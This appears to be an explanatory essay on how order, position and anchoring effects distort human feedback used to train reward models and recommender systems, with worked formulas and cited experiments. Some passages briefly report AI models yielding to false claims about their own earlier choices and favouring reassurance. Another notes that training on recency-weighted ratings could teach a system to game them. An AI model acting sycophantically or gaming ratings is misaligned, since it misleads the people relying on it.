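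On the scale of our formula, the bonus for the favoured position is roughly 0.17 for the human raters, and 0.8 and 1.8 for the simulated users. With random positions, a bonus of 0.17 shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.99, while a bonus of 1.8 cuts it to about half. With fixed positions, even a bonus of 0.17 changes that gap by 17%. For human raters like these, randomising the positions matters far more than correcting for the shrinking afterwards.

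*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time. All three AI models in the study favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The even split among people doesn't quite prove that position had no effect on them. If half the raters added 1 to the first response's score and half added 1 to the second's, the overall split would be 50–50, but a true gap of 1 between the responses would still shrink to 0.80.

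### When a smaller gap matters

Shrinking does little harm if a developer only wants to know which answer is best. It also does little harm in best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, because this method uses only the ranking.

Shrinking matters more when the developer adds rewards together. Suppose answer A is more helpful than B by 1 and B is safer by 0.9, so A should win by 0.1. If the helpfulness reward comes from people with a position bonus of 1, and the safety reward comes from an automatic check without one, A's advantage in helpfulness shrinks to 0.80. B then wins by 0.1, even though each reward on its own still ranks the two answers correctly.

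It also matters when training weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the language model too much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(5), or 148. A gap of 0.80 multiplies them by only exp(4), or 55.

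The developer can't correct every gap with a single value of λ, because a bonus of 1 shrinks very small gaps by 21% and a gap of 3 by only 13%. Lowering λ to 0.16 would work if every gap shrank by a fifth. A single value also fails if people show a strong position effect for long answers and almost none for short ones.

### Shifts that many raters share

The 69% in the position example is an average over two situations, one in which A comes first and one in which B does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk generalize this argument. They suppose that a rater's preferences depend on her state at the time, which the developer doesn't record. The reward model then fits an average of the preferences people have in different states.

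The states they have in mind come from stressful working conditions, but "has just read an excellent answer" would also fit the mathematics. Let p0 be the chance of preferring A to B in the ordinary state, f the share of judgements that people make in the altered state, and δ the change in the chance of preferring A in that state. The rate in the data is

p0 + f × δ

If 20% of judgements come from the altered state, and that state makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. This 3-point shift doesn't depend on the number of raters, so collecting more data of the same kind won't reduce it. If nearly everyone is in the altered state, the reward model learns almost the full 15-point shift.

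A split of 53–47 corresponds to a small reward gap of 0.12, but training can turn it into a larger change in behaviour. Suppose the shift favours answers that open with reassurance, and the language model originally opens 20% of its answers that way. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the formula gives 22% after training when λ is 1 and 45% when λ is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues show that the change also depends on how often the model already behaves in the favoured way, so a model that almost never opens with reassurance would change much less.

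If raters shift together, the average shift stays the same but becomes harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula that divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. If each rater judges the same pair once, the standard error of the choice rate is about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, which is too large to reliably detect a 3-point shift in that pair.

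Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strained raters prefer immediate and unconditional validation, but they don't show that such a shift occurs. Their numbers are illustrations, and most of their evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. As part of their plan to test the hypothesis, they would give existing models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how soon and how strongly the answers validate the user. This could show whether models behave as the hypothesis predicts, but not whether the raters' state was the cause. Testing the cause would require controlled experiments or records of what each rater had seen. The hypothesis would look weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

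### Hidden context and the wrong average

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. They apply it to differences between annotators, mixed instructions and irrational choices, but an item the annotator saw earlier also fits the definition. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an item to each alternative. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the model ranks items this way even if it has infinitely many comparisons and is flexible enough to learn any pattern.

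Ranking items by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that might mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grants. But 80% of users choose the answer without them, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. A model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings of these values would learn the right average.

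The order in which raters see answers could have the same effect. Most raters might slightly prefer an answer without a safety warning, while those who have just seen a dangerous mistake strongly prefer an answer with a warning. The comparisons would then reflect how many raters had seen the mistake, but not how much more the warning mattered to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking by average value does survive if the hidden context adds an independent random disturbance with the same distribution to every item. Asymmetric transfer doesn't meet this requirement, because the size of the disturbance depends on the item.

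### Tests that share the distortion

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If those comparisons came from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same distortion. In the example where A always comes first, the model learns a gap of 2 and predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. They do in the test set, so the model looks perfect even though the gap is twice what it should be.

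A fixed order in the test can also make a poor evaluator look excellent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that learned to predict which of two replies people prefer. An earlier version of the study always put the preferred reply first in the test, and the evaluator scored 94.9%. But in 75.8% of the pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. With the replies in random order, it would have scored between 57% and 65%, depending on how long it had trained.

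A developer could detect this problem with a small test set that presents each pair in both orders. To detect an influence from earlier pairs, such as a run of excellent answers, the developer would also have to vary those earlier pairs.

### Choices that people don't recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when a reply they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies, shown side by side in random positions, and picked the better reply in each pair. For ten of the pairs, the next page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four of those ten, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

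Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The justifications suggest that people accepted the swapped choice less often than the 91% implies. In 21% of the swaps, the justification clearly drew on the reply shown on screen. In 34.5%, it drew on the reply the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page carefully. AI models sorted most of the justifications, with manual checks.

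The experiment mainly shows that asking raters to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. The 91% isn't an error rate for labels, because the swap happened after people had chosen, and ordinary labelling software would have stored the original choice.

This matters for order effects because people may not know that order influenced them. Wu cites a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. On the formula's scale, that is a bonus of about 1.4, much larger than the bonus for the four chatbots, perhaps because the stockings differed only in position.

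Using AI judges instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But some models apparently detected the false claim only by checking it against their own written reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had given a choice without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu urged the models to reconsider, they typically gave in about 91% of the time.

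### What flipped labels do to the reward

In another experiment, Wu flipped some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 chatbot comparisons, so that the rejected reply became the preferred one. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. Wu measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred reply higher, and the reward margin, the average amount by which it did so.

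Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For Gemma, which has 2 billion, it took 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa, the results were:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs in which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy fell by less than the share of changed preferences because some changes corrected wrong answers. But even a small fall can be a large part of the model's advantage over guessing. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, so accuracy drops to chance, 50%. The model therefore started at only about 67%, and a fall of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its 17-point advantage.

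The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this difference between margin and accuracy. If a fraction s of labels is flipped at random, a choice rate of p becomes

s + (1 − 2s) × p

For a true gap of 1, p is 73%. Flipping 23.5% of the labels lowers it to 62%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. The gap has halved, but the better item still wins most of the time as long as s is below 50%. Real models learn from limited data, so they make more mistakes as the gaps shrink.

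The same formula lets us compare a position effect with random flips. When the true gap is 1 and positions are random, a position bonus of 1 shrinks the gap as much as flipping 9% of the labels. A bonus of 0.17, like the one in the chatbot study, shrinks it as much as flipping 0.3%, which is far below the levels of corruption that halved the margins.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, either on the pairs with the largest reward margins (clear pairs) or on those with the smallest (close pairs). Flipping the clear pairs left most of the reward signal intact, but flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs flipped, DeBERTa changed its preference in 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs.

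Order effects also change close choices most. If A is better by 0.2, giving B a bonus of 1 lowers the share of people who choose A from 55% to 31%. If A is better by 3, the share falls only from 95% to 88%. But Wu flipped all the closest pairs, whereas an order effect would push some choices the wrong way and others the right way if positions were random. The experiment is therefore a better guide to cases where an order effect consistently favours the worse of two similar answers.

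Wu also tested whether the corrupted models still picked good replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected replies. They scored 0.335 higher than a random reply when the selecting model was trained on unaltered labels, but almost no higher when half its labels were flipped. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the model used for the final scoring was itself one of the reward models, this test measures how far the others departed from it, not how much people would have liked the replies.

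The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. The flips made quality harder to learn, so the models partly used simple cues like length instead, even though the flips themselves didn't favour long replies.

None of these experiments tested anchoring. Wu didn't vary what people had seen earlier, and the flipped labels weren't based on real order effects. The results show how much wrong labels can harm a reward model, and that ordinary accuracy is a weak indicator of that harm. They don't measure how many labels anchoring changes. They may understate the harm when anchoring always favours the same kind of answer, because such a bias creates a false reward as well as shrinking the real ones.

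### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer who suspects some labels could make them count for less. Horter and colleagues do this by varying β, the factor in the Bradley–Terry formula that describes how reliably people pick the better item. They give each comparison its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, then estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. β is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. For their larger dataset, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05.

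At the start of training, when the reward model scores both responses equally, each comparison pushes their scores apart in proportion to its β. Suppose three people make a biased choice and one makes the right choice. With the values above, the biased choices have a combined weight of about 0.15 (3 × 0.05), compared with 0.95 for the right one. Giving everyone the same lower β wouldn't help, because the biased choices would still outweigh the right one by three to one.

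Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. They created the labels themselves, usually with three biased choices for every correct one, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy on the larger dataset was:

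| Biased choices for each correct one | Same β for every comparison | Separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method worked even when most labels were wrong, a case where averaging fails. It barely changed scores on a separate test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset, the model again did far better than with a fixed β, but its improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

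The gains depended on whether the judge could detect the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores there.

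This is a serious limitation for order effects. In the test, the judge could look for signs of bias in the text of each question and answer. But if a rater picks a mediocre answer because the previous pair was terrible, nothing in the current pair shows it. The judge would need the rater's earlier pairs as input, and nobody has shown that it could use them well. If it can't distinguish choices affected by order from those that weren't, the results for the four hardest biases suggest that varying β would make almost no difference.

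The method also lets an AI judge decide which human choices to discount. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and argue that they discount choices only where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. That defence is weaker for order effects in judgements of taste, because if seeing B changes what someone thinks of A, her later choice may be as genuine as her earlier one.

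The developer can calculate the right weight for a simple position effect without a judge. Suppose the first item gets a bonus of 1, A is better by 1, and A always comes first, so people choose it 88.1% of the time. If she counts each choice of the first item as exp(−1), or 0.37, of a vote, A gets 32.4 votes to B's 11.9. These odds of 2.7 to 1 correspond to the true gap of 1. But she has to know the size of the bonus, and she can estimate it only if people judged at least some pairs in both orders.

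## When the learning system chooses what people judge next

A developer can show every pair in both orders only if she has all the items before she starts. A robot that learns from people's ratings produces new items during training, and each one depends on how people rated the last. People can't watch the robot perform skillfully before it has performed clumsily, so the better items come later and the developer can't shuffle them.

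Order and quality can also become linked when a system chooses the comparisons it estimates will be most informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two items is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that people choose the first. This is 0.25 when the items are equally good and 0.045 when one leads by three log-odds units, so the system keeps choosing close pairs, where order effects can most easily change which item people choose. The pairs may get closer as the system's estimates improve, so a rater may seem to become less consistent only because the comparisons are getting harder.

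A recommender system can itself provide the anchor. It shows someone a prediction of how much she will like a film, asks afterwards how much she liked it, and learns from her answer.

### A rater who gets used to better behaviour

Suppose a rater scores four attempts by a robot, with qualities of 40, 60, 60 and 60. Her reference level starts at 40 and moves halfway toward each attempt's quality after she rates it. She rates each attempt at its quality minus half the rise in her reference level since the start.

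| Attempt | Quality | Reference level before the attempt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 |

A learner that treats these ratings as a fixed reward will infer that the robot got worse after the second attempt, although its quality stayed the same. If the robot continued at 60, the ratings would settle at 50, hiding half its improvement. This is the contrast effect from earlier sections, but here the system's own success causes it.

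The learner might even return to worse behaviour. If the second attempt had been worth 55 and the next two 60, the ratings would have been 40, 55, 56.3 and 53.1. The better behaviour would average 54.7 over its two attempts, slightly less than the worse one's 55. Adding raters wouldn't help if they all watched the same progression.

### Praise that depends on how the learner is doing

This rater changes her standards without meaning to, but a trainer might do so on purpose. The trainer might praise a poor attempt because it is an improvement, then criticise an equally poor one a week later because the learner can now do better.

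MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback like this. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 and 50, with punishments at one end, praise and treats at the other, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

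The dog actually followed a script. On its first two walks, it crossed the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the group. On the third walk, it took the detour in every group. People in all three groups therefore judged the same first step of that walk, after seeing different behaviour on the first two.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Average feedback on the same later step | Median |
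|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step tended to earn praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. The group that judged it after bad behaviour differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but it doesn't easily explain why the same step earned praise from one group and punishment from another.

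Comparison with the dog's past behavior doesn't fully explain the feedback either. People whose dog had always taken the detour saw no change, so this explanation predicts feedback near zero, but they gave the most negative feedback. They were probably also comparing the dog's route with the best one. The researchers had told people beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" and shown them examples. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on what people believe about the learner, but not that their standards drift unprompted during a session.

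### A learning rule for relative feedback

Suppose a trainer reports only how far each attempt exceeds her reference level. Her feedback is 0, 20, 10 and 5 for the four attempts in the first example. If the learner treats these numbers as the value of its behaviour, its best behaviour seems to be losing value. The numbers make sense as instructions to do more of the same, because the trainer has less to correct each time.

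MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the system usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. While the system nearly always chooses the worst action, V is about 0, so the middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about +5. Once the system nearly always chooses the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A trainer who first praises the middle action and later punishes it is therefore consistent. The best action's advantage also falls, from about 10 to about 0, although it is still the best action.

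The researchers' algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f to change how likely the system is to repeat the action:

change in parameters = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the system's parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Dividing by the probability stops common actions from gaining an advantage just because the system takes them often. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the parameters unchanged.

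If a trainer becomes stricter and lowers her feedback by the same amount for every action in a situation, the average update stays the same. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so equal changes in feedback cancel out on average. A moving reference level therefore does no lasting harm as long as it doesn't depend on which action the system has just taken, though it can make individual updates noisier.

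TAMER, an earlier method, learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one demonstration, the researchers used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it moved forward because the small reward had lowered the robot's estimate of the value of staying. For example, if staying had a value of 5 and moving a value of 4, averaging in a reward of 1 would lower the value of staying to 3. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

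COACH taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers trained the robot, using strategies that suited COACH, so the demonstration doesn't show how well either method works with ordinary users. COACH is also mathematically guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve, but only with the right kind of feedback, such as feedback that equals the advantage on average. The feedback people gave in the dog experiment did not quite meet that condition, because they punished a dog that always took the detour, even though taking it again had zero advantage.

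Later work kept the idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels and tested it in Minecraft. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes feedback as depending on the quality of the behaviour a trainer has already seen. This is closer to an order effect than dependence on the system's current behaviour is. The difference matters when a new trainer joins, because she hasn't seen the early failures and may punish behaviour her predecessor would have praised, even though the system is the same.

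### Predictions that pull the ratings

In the dog experiment, the learner's past behaviour changed people's feedback. A recommender system can do this more directly by displaying a number. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied the effect in three laboratory experiments, published in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

In one experiment, 197 people rated television shows they knew, and most then watched a show that the system predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some saw the real prediction beforehand, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the real one, and those who saw the lowered prediction rated it 0.12 below. People who saw the real prediction rated the show 0.13 stars above it on average, almost the same as the 0.14 for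 people who saw none.

In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predicted ratings that had been shifted by amounts that varied from joke to joke. Raising the prediction by 1.5 stars moved the average rating to 0.53 stars above the real prediction, and lowering it by 1.5 stars moved the average to 0.53 stars below. Over the whole range, each star of shift moved ratings by about 0.35 stars. The effect was roughly linear, so even a small error in a prediction should pull ratings a little.

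The remaining experiment helps show when the pull occurs. People watched the same comedy episode and saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after 1.5 | Average rating after 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before, described as tentative and from a system in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

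The effect was about as strong when people saw the prediction after watching, so it can't depend on the prediction changing how they experience the episode. The prediction probably influences them when they choose a rating, although it could also affect how they remember the episode. When the system seemed unreliable, the difference was no longer significant. People apparently took the prediction as information, so a recommender may distort its own data more when people trust it.

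The researchers then looked for a display that would prevent the bias. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared seven ways of presenting predictions for jokes, after moving the real predictions up or down by one star. The gap between ratings after high and low predictions ranged from 0.45 stars with a binary verdict to 0.80 with a precise number, and was 0.67 with a row of stars. The binary verdict may have worked best because it gives people the least information.

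Showing the prediction in a different format from the one people used to answer also reduced the bias. The gap averaged about 0.75 stars when both were numbers or both were on a graphical scale, and about 0.52 when the formats differed. A number on the screen is easier to copy when the answer is also a number, which Adomavicius and colleagues call scale compatibility. They conclude that this explains only part of the bias, which fits with some bias remaining when the formats differed.

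Hiding the prediction worked much better. When people saw no prediction, their average rating differed from the system's average prediction by only 0.005 stars. Individual predictions were less accurate, missing by about 0.68 stars on average in a separate test, but they were not consistently too high or too low.

### Learning from ratings the system has influenced

Once the system learns from these ratings, its past predictions influence the data it learns from. Suppose someone would rate a film 3 on her own, and each star of error in the displayed prediction moves her rating 0.35 stars toward that prediction. If the system predicts 4, she gives the film 3.35. The prediction was wrong by one star, but the recorded error is only 0.65. The system's error appears about a third smaller than it is, and a developer can't detect this by comparing predictions with ratings.

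An accidental error fades more slowly when people are influenced by the average of earlier ratings. Suppose everyone would rate a film 3, but the first person clicks 4.5 by mistake, and each later person sees the average so far. After ten ratings, the average is 3.37, compared with 3.15 if people had ignored the displayed average. After 100 ratings, the figures are 3.08 and 3.02.

Persistent errors are worse because the loop enlarges them. Suppose a shop displays every prediction one star too high to encourage sales, and uses each round of ratings to make the next predictions. The first round of ratings is 0.35 stars too high. The shop adds another star to the predictions based on those ratings, so the next display is 1.35 stars too high and the second round of ratings is 0.35 × 1.35 = 0.47 stars too high. The error in the ratings eventually settles at 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54 stars. This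 assumes that people keep trusting the display, which they might not do if it often misled them.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the influence of the system's predictions on later ratings "preference pollution". They distinguish it from a second distortion, which arises because people mostly rate what they choose to watch. The system influences that choice, so the rated films aren't a fair sample of all films.

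The distinction matters because the usual remedy for an unfair sample doesn't remove pollution. Suppose 50 films are worth 4 stars to someone and 50 are worth 2, and she rates 40 of the better ones but only 10 of the worse ones. Her average rating is 3.6, although the average film is worth 3 to her. If the developer divides each rating by the chance that she would rate that kind of film, the better films contribute 40 × 4/0.8 = 200 and the worse ones 10 × 2/0.2 = 100. Dividing the total by 100 films gives the correct average of 3. But if the displayed predictions had raised every rating by 0.35, the weighted average would be 3.35, because weighting makes up for missing ratings but doesn't correct errors in the existing ones.

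Removing those errors afterwards is difficult. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift in the prediction and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person rated only 40 jokes with a prediction. Still, the spread supports the warning in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* that a single correction won't suit everyone.

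Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, are more optimistic. They report that, under certain assumptions, they can recover people's own preferences from a single table of ratings, without knowing when people gave the ratings. They also used synthetic and real data to test their measure of the recommender's influence. As with earlier corrections for order, the result is only as good as the assumptions about how the recommender influences ratings. Researchers could check those assumptions against ratings that people gave without seeing predictions.

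### How an episode ends

A system also affects the order of events within a single item. When someone rates a whole conversation, or a minute of a robot's behaviour, she combines many moments into one judgement. Many learning methods assume that she adds up the value of each moment, so their order doesn't matter.

Cockburn and colleagues tested this in 2017 by having people drag a square onto a target on a computer. In some tasks the software snapped the square into place, and in others it snapped the square to the wrong place and people had to correct it. Participants completed two series with the same tasks in different orders, then chose which series they would rather repeat.

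In the first experiment, with 46 people, 63% preferred having the helpful tasks at the end rather than the start, and 63% preferred the opposite order for the unhelpful ones. Neither result was significant (p = 0.1 for both). The researchers then made the unhelpful tasks more annoying and surrounded the helpful or unhelpful tasks with neutral ones. They recruited 73 new people and gave about half of them the helpful tasks and the rest the unhelpful ones.

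| Preference tested | People who had it | p |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful tasks at the end over the start | 68% | 0.047 |
| Helpful tasks at the end over the middle | 81% | < 0.001 |
| Unhelpful tasks at the start over the end | 74% | 0.006 |
| Unhelpful tasks in the middle over the end | 60% | 0.31 |
| Helpful tasks at the start over the middle | 51% | 1 |
| Unhelpful tasks in the middle over the start | 37% | 0.18 |

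Three of the four tests involving the end of a series showed recency, meaning that the last events had extra influence. The tests for primacy, in the last two rows, found no extra influence of the first events. With only 35 to 37 people in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

The order of the two series also mattered. When the series with a helpful end came second, 94% preferred it to the one with a helpful start, but when it came first, only 42% did. The effect of a good ending may fade quickly, or people may have favoured whichever series they had just finished. The order made no difference in the matching comparison with unhelpful tasks, so a general preference for the latest series can't fully explain the result.

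A good ending can also matter for a sound reason. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people's choices between short segments of behaviour. They compared the same two formulas as in the van game, summed reward (partial return) and regret. When actions have predictable results:

regret = value of start state − (summed reward + value of end state)

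The value of a state is the total reward the system could still collect from there if it acted perfectly. Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1, so the start state is worth −10. In one segment, the robot takes two steps toward the goal and ends in a state worth −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away and ends in a state worth −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts a 50–50 split. Using regret instead, the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first segment.

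Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real human preferences better than summed reward. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. One of their examples compares a car speeding toward a wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses points during the segment, but it ends in a much better position.

Regret can't explain the results with the dragging tasks. If two episodes start in the same state and run to completion, nothing remains to be gained after either, so their regret differs only if their summed rewards differ. The two series contained the same tasks, but people still preferred the one with the better ending. This suggests people's memories gave extra weight to the last few tasks.

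A system that learns from short segments could confuse the two explanations. If people prefer clips that end well, the system may learn that the final state leads to something good, when people just remember the ending best. A developer can check this by asking people to compare complete episodes made from the same parts in different orders. If they still prefer episodes that end well, the reason can't be the value of what comes next, because nothing follows a complete episode.

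Recency could also teach a system to improve the last answer and neglect the earlier ones. Suppose a conversation has ten answers worth 5 points each, and a person's rating is half the average answer plus half the last one. Improving every answer by 0.5 adds 5 points in total and raises her rating to 5.5. Improving only the last answer by 3 adds fewer points but raises her rating to 6.65. Training on such ratings would favor the second change, which might suit a developer who only wants people to come back, but not one who wants the whole conversation to be useful.

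### Keeping later ratings comparable

The developer can't stop the system from improving, but she can save earlier versions and occasionally show raters behaviour from those versions again. In the first example, the rater's reference level is 57.5 after the fourth attempt. If the rater then sees the original version, worth 40, she rates it 40 − 8.75 = 31.25. She rated the better behaviour 52.5 just before, so the gap is 21.25, close to the true gap of 20. Comparing that 52.5 with the original version's first rating of 40 would give a gap of only 12.5.

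Showing old behaviour also lowers the rater's reference level to 48.75, so if the next attempt is worth 60, it gets a rating of 55.6 instead of 51.3. The developer should therefore insert old behaviour at random times, so that this effect doesn't favour one new version over another.

Old behaviour is useful for comparisons too. If people compare behaviours worth 40 and 45 early in training, then ones worth 60 and 65 later, their choices might look the same both times. The Bradley–Terry model learns only differences, so it can't use these choices to determine that the later pair is better. Comparing some new behaviour with old behaviour links the two periods. A fairly recent version works best, because nearly everyone will prefer a skilled robot to one that falls over, and such a predictable choice gives little information about the size of the gap.

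Two fixed reference clips can show whether raters have changed how far apart they place items on the scale, as well as how strict they are. Suppose the clips got 30 and 70 at the start but later get 25 and 55. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 30, so each point now represents a larger difference. A new clip rated 50 is 25 points above the lower reference. On the original scale, that is 25 × 40/30, or about 33 points above 30, which gives a rating of about 63. With only one reference clip, the developer would have to assume that raters had shifted every rating by the same amount.

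The choice of clips matters. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, by Toker, Sarne and Schler, studied people who labelled the sentiment of reviews one after another. It found that starting with a small, carefully chosen set of reviews could reduce anchoring, but the result depended on which reviews were in the set. If the system keeps improving, the developer would also have to add better clips later and keep some of the old ones to connect the two scales.

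Repeating the same item shows whether a rater has changed. Suppose 100 people rate a clip early and again late, with a standard deviation of 20 points each time and a correlation of 0.5 between the early and late ratings. The average change then has a standard error of 2 points, so a drop of 8.75 points, like the one for the old behaviour, would be easy to detect. Using new clips from the same saved version would keep people from repeating a remembered answer, but the clips would vary more in quality.

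The most reliable safeguard for predictions is to hide them from a random share of users until they have given their ratings. Hiding them only on the rating screen isn't enough, because in the television experiment a prediction shown before a 20-minute episode still affected people's ratings. The developer can use the ratings made without predictions to measure the system's real accuracy and to estimate how much seeing predictions shifts everyone else's ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, the average of 400 ratings made without predictions has a standard error of 0.05 stars.

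After training, she can also show new raters saved behaviour from every stage, in a separate random order for each person. Each rater's earlier ratings will still influence their later ones, but the best behaviour will no longer always come last.
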